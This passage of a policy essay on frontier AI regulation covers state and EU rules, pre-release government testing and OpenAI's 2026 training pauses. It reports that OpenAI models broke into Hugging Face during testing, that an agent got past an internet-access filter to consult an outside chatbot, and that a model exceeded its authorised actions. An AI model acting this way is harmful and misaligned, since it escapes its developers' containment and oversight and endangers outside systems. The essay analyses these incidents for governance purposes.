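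SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This matters because a company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents gives officials more time to respond, but neither state's deadline helps recover model weights that have already spread.

These laws largely let developers write their own standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them. ARI wants stronger federal rules, so it has reason to stress these problems. Still, a duty to follow a published plan is weaker than a duty to have an adequate one, particularly if the company can rewrite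 the plan.

According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a stricter proposal, which would create a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Every frontier developer would have to obey its rules but could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could change technical standards faster than a legislature could. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle development, but Lawfare's article argues that careful design can limit both problems.

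#### Small, anonymous and foreign developers

A revenue threshold spares start-ups from paperwork, but a start-up can have a dangerous model before it has much income. Investors may pay for a very large training run, and the company may release the result for free. California partly addresses this by imposing some duties on every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue. A small team that fine-tunes another developer's model would normally still not be covered.

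Anonymous uploaders are a more basic difficulty for laws that regulate companies. The account that posted Mistral's leaked Miqu model had no safety framework for a regulator to inspect, and the hobbyists who merged the model had no company to regulate. Such laws can punish the developer that failed to protect the weights, and perhaps deter the next leak, but they can do little about the people who pass on the file.

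The American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high to cover most foreign companies. As of October, the largest training run behind a released Chinese model had used about a fifth of that, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Several Chinese models are strong enough to worry American officials, but their training runs are too small to bring their developers under SB 53, even if California could enforce it in China. The EU's threshold is low enough to cover a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

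EU law also applies to foreign developers that put models on the EU market, and requires most of them to appoint a representative there. A foreign developer can avoid becoming the provider if its terms clearly exclude Europe. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider. These rules give officials someone in their jurisdiction to deal with, but don't let them supervise training in China.

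Governments could try to agree on common rules, but they would need a way to check compliance. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that verification is much harder for AI development than for earlier technologies with military uses. This seems right for small training runs and for know-how. The largest runs are easier to find because they need so many chips, so a company-based system probably works best alongside some control of hardware.

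A government with jurisdiction over a developer has more influence over the next model if it supervises the company than if it controls the current model's weights. Officials can ask how the company is training the next model and who may use it before release. Once the company publishes a model's weights, supervision mostly covers its future work, because other people can already run and alter the published model.

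### Testing before release

A June 2026 US executive order and a later White House framework set up government testing of frontier models before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and in August the White House exempted open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

The exemption makes political sense, since American officials can't order a Chinese company to submit a model and may not want to burden its American competitors. But it is hard to defend as a safety rule, because it leaves out the releases for which testing beforehand matters most. If testers miss a problem in a hosted model, the provider can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June, but the developer of an open-weight model can only deal with problems before publication.

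The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on American companies. ARI says that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases using unspecified criteria. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and every developer knows about the letter to Anthropic. A company with a hosted model may find it safer to cooperate than to refuse.

Kimi K3 was tested without such pressure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The assessment gave defenders a warning, but neither institute had the power to make Moonshot wait, and the company published the weights that month.

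Testers also have to decide which version of a model to examine. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Customers normally get a hosted model with its safeguards on. Testing without them is realistic for open weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and train away the refusals.

Reviewing a release affects who may run a model and on what terms. A review can lead to changes in the weights or a delay, but under a voluntary programme the developer must agree to either. After an open release, a bad review result can still persuade reputable companies to avoid the model, but it can't give the developer or the government back the power to stop others from using it.

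Some failures happen before a model is released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while the company was testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. A test of GPT-6 Astra before its September launch could not have prevented that attack. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how developers run and contain their models.

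### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI responded to the attack by intervening in its own pipeline. On 18 August it said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

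In a later incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

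OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions relied on powers that a government can hardly exercise by controlling a model's weights. OpenAI could stop altering its models, delay their successors and keep the public from running GPT-6.1 Astra. It could act within days because it ran the machines and employed the people who understood the failure. But no published rule specified when it should stop or what would justify starting again, and commercial pressure may make the next pause harder.

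The pauses could not undo the July attack or affect the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people had already downloaded. They also didn't bind other developers, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent all released new models by mid-November. A long pause by one company could let rivals catch up, but a two-week pause would set it back relatively little. If the frontier on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, a company that stopped all progress for two weeks would lose about half a point.

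OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but unless it deletes the weights, someone could still steal them, and its staff could still use the model internally. Laws that apply only once a model is publicly released would not cover either risk. The European life-cycle duties and California's rules on unreleased weights and internal use at least give officials grounds to ask about these risks.
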